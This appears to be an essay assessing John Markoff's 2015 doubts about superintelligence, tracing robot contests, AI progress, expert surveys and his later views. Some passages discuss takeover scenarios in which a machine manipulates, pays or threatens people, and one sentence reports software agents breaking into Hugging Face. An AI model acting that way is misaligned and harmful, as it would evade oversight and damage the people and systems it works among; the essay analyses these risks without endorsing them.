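Markoff already doubted the warnings about superintelligence before the robots fell at the finals in Pomona. For its annual question of 2015, the online magazine Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, Markoff (2015) replied that he saw no evidence that such machines were close, although he expected AI soon to imitate much of what people do. He later used the finals as a vivid example in interviews while he built a wider case.

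### From the contest to the singularity

By July Markoff was blunter, telling Edge "I simply don't see it" about the threat that Gates, Musk and Hawking saw. He thought their fear rested on a belief that technology improves exponentially because computer chips do, but he had discovered that the price of a transistor had not fallen for two years. After recounting the contest, he added that AI had made no breakthroughs in planning and thinking. He predicted that 2045 would look more like 2015 than people expected.

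In Whitman College's *Rise of the Robots*, an interview from that autumn, the computer scientist Janet Davis asked Markoff how far automation could go in the next two decades. He called the finals "a ground truth". In May he had used the phrase for a reality check on mobile robots, but now he applied it to planning and common sense in general. He said that 24 groups of first-rate roboticists had almost two years and millions of dollars, and that most of them failed. His claim that most failed is true only if passing means completing all eight tasks.

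That year Bishop, a journalist at the technology site GeekWire, asked Markoff in front of a Seattle audience how likely it was that machines would be self-aware by 2045. "Absolutely zero," Markoff said. He also said zero when Bishop asked whether his four-year-old daughter would be riding in a fully autonomous car in twelve years, when she reached driving age. That deadline is 2027, and Waymo's driverless taxis are already on the road. The forecast about self-awareness is harder to check because there is no agreed test for it, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines being self-aware. But Markoff was just as certain about the cars, which is a reason to give less weight to his forecast about self-awareness.

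In April 2016 he set out the case in the New York Times, a month after AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Markoff (2016), in *When Is the Singularity?*, links to the Terminator article but never mentions the contest. He gave four other reasons for doubt:

- Biologists do not understand intelligence well enough to give computers a good model to simulate.
- AI researchers have a long history of promising too much.
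- Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, seemed about to stall.
- Most AI researchers discounted an intelligence explosion.

Only his fifth argument, the lack of progress in planning, has much to do with the robots.

### Danger without a body

In a list of AI myths on its website, the Future of Life Institute disputes the inference from clumsy robots to doubts about superintelligence. It argues that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection to do harm, since it might outwit financial markets or manipulate political leaders online. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had explained on Edge in November 2014 why such a machine might do harm. A system that optimises some quantities will often push the ones missing from its goal to extreme values. For example, a program told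 only to cut a hospital's costs might let waiting times grow without limit. The better the system is at making decisions, the more damage such an omission can do, even if the system has no body.

Even a machine built to kill need not walk. Leek (2015), in *Autonomous killing machines won't look like the Terminator*, pointed out that it would probably be a drone, since drones could already fly and the software to choose and recognise people was much simpler than a human-like mind. A drone is still a physical machine, so this is not an example of danger from software alone. But it weakens the reassurance in Markoff's headline, because robots' trouble with stairs and door handles is weak evidence about the limits of a machine that flies.

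Markoff told Bishop about Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot he had reported on, which people in China used mostly on their phones. It had 20 million users, and a quarter of them had typed "I love you" to it. This shows that people can form an attachment to a program that has no body and, in 2015, had very little intelligence, though it doesn't show that a chatbot could talk people into something dangerous.

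A good reply on Markoff's side is that physical work exposes weak planning, because a robot keeps meeting situations that nobody prepared it for. Markoff told Whitman College about a test proposed by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a machine has to assemble furniture from a bag of Ikea parts. Davis observed that this takes common sense and an understanding of the human body as well as perception. A program might pass written exams without common sense or that understanding. A takeover would also eventually require physical work, since somebody has to run the power stations, repair the servers and make the chips. As long as robots cannot do those jobs, a machine that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity.

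The point about electricity is a strong objection to one scenario, in which a machine suddenly exterminates everyone and carries on alone. It is a weaker objection to a machine that works through people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. At Pomona, people did much of the thinking and robots did the physical work. The reverse is at least as practical. Other kinds of harm require no physical work. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's software agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

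Whether poor physical performance reveals a general weakness in reasoning is a separate question, which researchers can settle much better by testing software than by testing robots.

### Planning and thinking since 2015

In 2016 Markoff attributed AlphaGo's victory to advances in pattern recognition, which was only part of the explanation. Its neural networks suggested promising moves and evaluated positions, but the program also searched ahead through many possible continuations of the game. This is a form of planning, though it is easier than planning at a disaster site because Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

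Markoff had better evidence from the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers were trying to build programs that could pass school tests. He told Bishop that they had shown him how badly their software recognised arrows in diagrams. Four years later the institute's program Aristo correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science test. The researchers had left out the questions with diagrams, so Aristo did not solve the problem Markoff had seen, but it still did far better than he had led his audience to expect.

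Progress on longer tasks has been faster. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI agents complete about half the time. In March 2025 it put the best model at about an hour and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The New York Times (2026) reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm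 for 3-SAT", saying that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

These results need long chains of reasoning, which Pratt and Markoff found missing in 2015. Markoff described the field fairly at the time, but the lack of a breakthrough was a poor guide to when one would come. Russell likes to illustrate this with an example from September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

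In 2026 AI systems settled a famous question in computer science, while humanoid robots still struggled in unfamiliar homes. Markoff expected machines to be slow to take over work made up of many different unstructured tasks, and he has been right about physical work. Robots have probably lagged partly because a computer can check a proof or test a program automatically, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Nobody has such an easy and reliable check for tidying a living room. The gap between AI systems and robots is the best evidence against inferring the limits of machine intelligence from the clumsiness of robots.

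### Chips, broken promises and brains

Markoff was right that chips were improving more slowly, but AI did not depend on that improvement alone. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Even fourfold growth multiplies computing power about a million times in ten years, whereas doubling every two years multiplies it 32 times. Companies bought many more chips, ran them for longer and designed new ones for neural networks. Google announced in May 2016, for example, that AlphaGo had played Lee on processors of Google's own design, and put their advantage at about three generations of Moore's Law.

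This growth cannot continue forever, because companies will run out of money or electricity, so slower progress in chips may still matter. But Markoff went too far when he wrote that the singularity is "predicated on Moore's Law". That reasonably describes the argument of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from computing trends to a singularity in 2045. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that improve their own designs, which they could do through better software on the same chips.

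Past promises about thinking machines were indeed broken. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy would have a thinking machine in about a year for about $100,000. In the early 1960s John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told his Pentagon funders that human-level intelligence would take a decade. These failures are a good reason to distrust dates from people who want money or attention, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). But a technology that eventually works may have had as many failed forecasts as one that never does, so past failures cannot show that the next forecast is wrong.

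The argument from biology works only against attempts to build AI by copying the brain. *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016) reviews Markoff's book together with one on the singularity by Murray Shanahan, who thought engineers might copy a brain neuron by neuron, starting with the 70 million in a mouse. That would require knowing a lot about brains. Developers of language models instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a good model of human intelligence. *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024) quotes McCarthy's remark that we understand our mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming", but fish can swim well without understanding how they do it.

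Surveys partly support Markoff's appeal to other researchers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, none said within ten years and over 90 per cent said more than 25 years or never. In a larger survey that year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Half thought this unlikely, and about three in ten thought it likely. So doubters outnumbered believers, but they were not the "vast majority" that Markoff described.

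His headline, "Probably Not in Your Lifetime", had less support. Respondents to Vincent Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey gave even odds of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, though some of them came from conferences devoted to the idea. Grace's respondents in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061, a date many of Markoff's younger readers could expect to live to see. In her 2023 survey the date was 2047, according to The Week's *The god in the machine*. Wallace-Wells (2025) reports in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* that between a third and a half of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something equally bad.

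None of these dates deserves much confidence. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when every occupation would be fully automated, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the answer was 2116. Still, anyone who relied on expert opinion in 2016 should have noticed that it was divided, and it has since moved away from Markoff's position.

### Reassurance from limited ability

Markoff's basic reassurance was that machines were not capable enough to be dangerous. METR gave a similar reassurance in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training.

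METR had better evidence than Markoff because it assessed the software that might do the damage, while he relied on robots' performance. It was also more careful, saying it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. But limited ability can reassure people only until the next large improvement. Markoff's readers in 2015 had years before software agents could do much by themselves, but the length of tasks agents can complete is now doubling every few months, so METR's readers may have much less time. They need to know whether the safeguards would work if the software were no longer so limited.

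### Augmentation, regulation and Markoff's later views

Markoff proposes augmentation, using computers to extend what people can do. His book "Machines of Loving Grace", published in August 2015, contrasts two researchers who worked near Stanford in the 1960s. McCarthy wanted to build a machine with all the abilities of a person, while Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted to make people more capable. Perkowitz reports that Markoff saw a paradox, because a technology that extends people's abilities can also displace them. For example, a program that lets one lawyer do the work of three can leave the other two without jobs.

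Markoff therefore put the responsibility on designers. At Whitman College, he described a talk called "How to NOT Build a Terminator", in which the roboticist Ron Arkin urged 200 builders of humanoid robots to think about the consequences of their designs. Markoff also assured Bishop that machines would not design themselves "in our lifetime". That already looks doubtful, since AI now writes much of the code that companies use to develop its successors.

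Designers do make such choices, but the proposal does not address Bostrom's and Russell's worry that designers can choose well and still build something that behaves differently from what they intended. Designers also don't always make the final decision. In a later interview with Fortin, in *Perspectives of an AI Legend*, Markoff discussed call centres, where a company can give its operators better tools or replace them, and acknowledged that profit margins may determine which it does.

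By August 2016, Markoff favoured regulation as one way to constrain those companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff*, RVZ (2016) asked whether he shared the concerns of people like Musk. "I share their concerns," he answered, but he rejected the suggestion that a singularity or a rapid advance to general AI might be near. He thought autonomous machines raised ethical and safety problems, and called regulation "an obvious response".

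His views had changed less than his tone, though this sounds like a retreat from "I simply don't see it". He had already told Bishop in 2015 that the warnings were useful because they made people discuss machines that make decisions, including decisions to kill, but he thought gene editing was a more likely existential threat. His main dispute with Musk and Hawking was about timing. A distant danger can still justify early work if the precautions take long enough to develop, a possibility the Terminator article leaves out.

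ChatGPT made him less sure about the timing. In Emerson Collective's *Technically Optimistic*, recorded in May 2023, he said "I'm so skeptical" when asked about AI's future impact, but he also called the new systems "a phase change". He said, accurately at the time, that the first agents built on language models made great demonstrations but "don't work yet". He also recalled his early article on the World Wide Web, from December 1993, which presented it as a store of information and missed the commerce that came to dominate it within two years.

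Markoff went further a year later, writing in his May 2024 essay that "we are now on the cusp of realizing McCarthy's vision as well". In early 2015 he had seen no evidence that the world was "on the cusp" of thinking machines. He qualified the new claim by noting that chatbots often make things up and that there were signs the AI revolution might come more slowly than its advocates claimed. This was still a large change, because nearly all his earlier arguments were reasons to think that such machines were far away.

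He asked whether Bostrom's fear of extinction was "misplaced" and whether the real threat was to what it means to be human. He worried about companies that build chatbots to manipulate their customers, and about people who come to depend on machines. His advice was to keep a clear line between human and machine, to use interfaces that people can remove, and to "verify, but never trust".

These worries are reasonable, but they do not make the older one less likely to come true. Markoff described the paperclip machine as a warning that AI will lack the human ability to reason about moral choices. Bostrom argued instead that a machine could understand morality perfectly well and still make paperclips, because understanding a value does not make it a goal. The danger Markoff now feared most also came from programs that talk, which, like Bostrom's machine, do not need a body.

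He discussed large language models again in February 2025 on the Core Memory podcast episode *On Steve Jobs, Drugs, AI, Risk and the Enduring Magic*. He is not known to have returned to the contest or revised his 2015 forecast in any later article.
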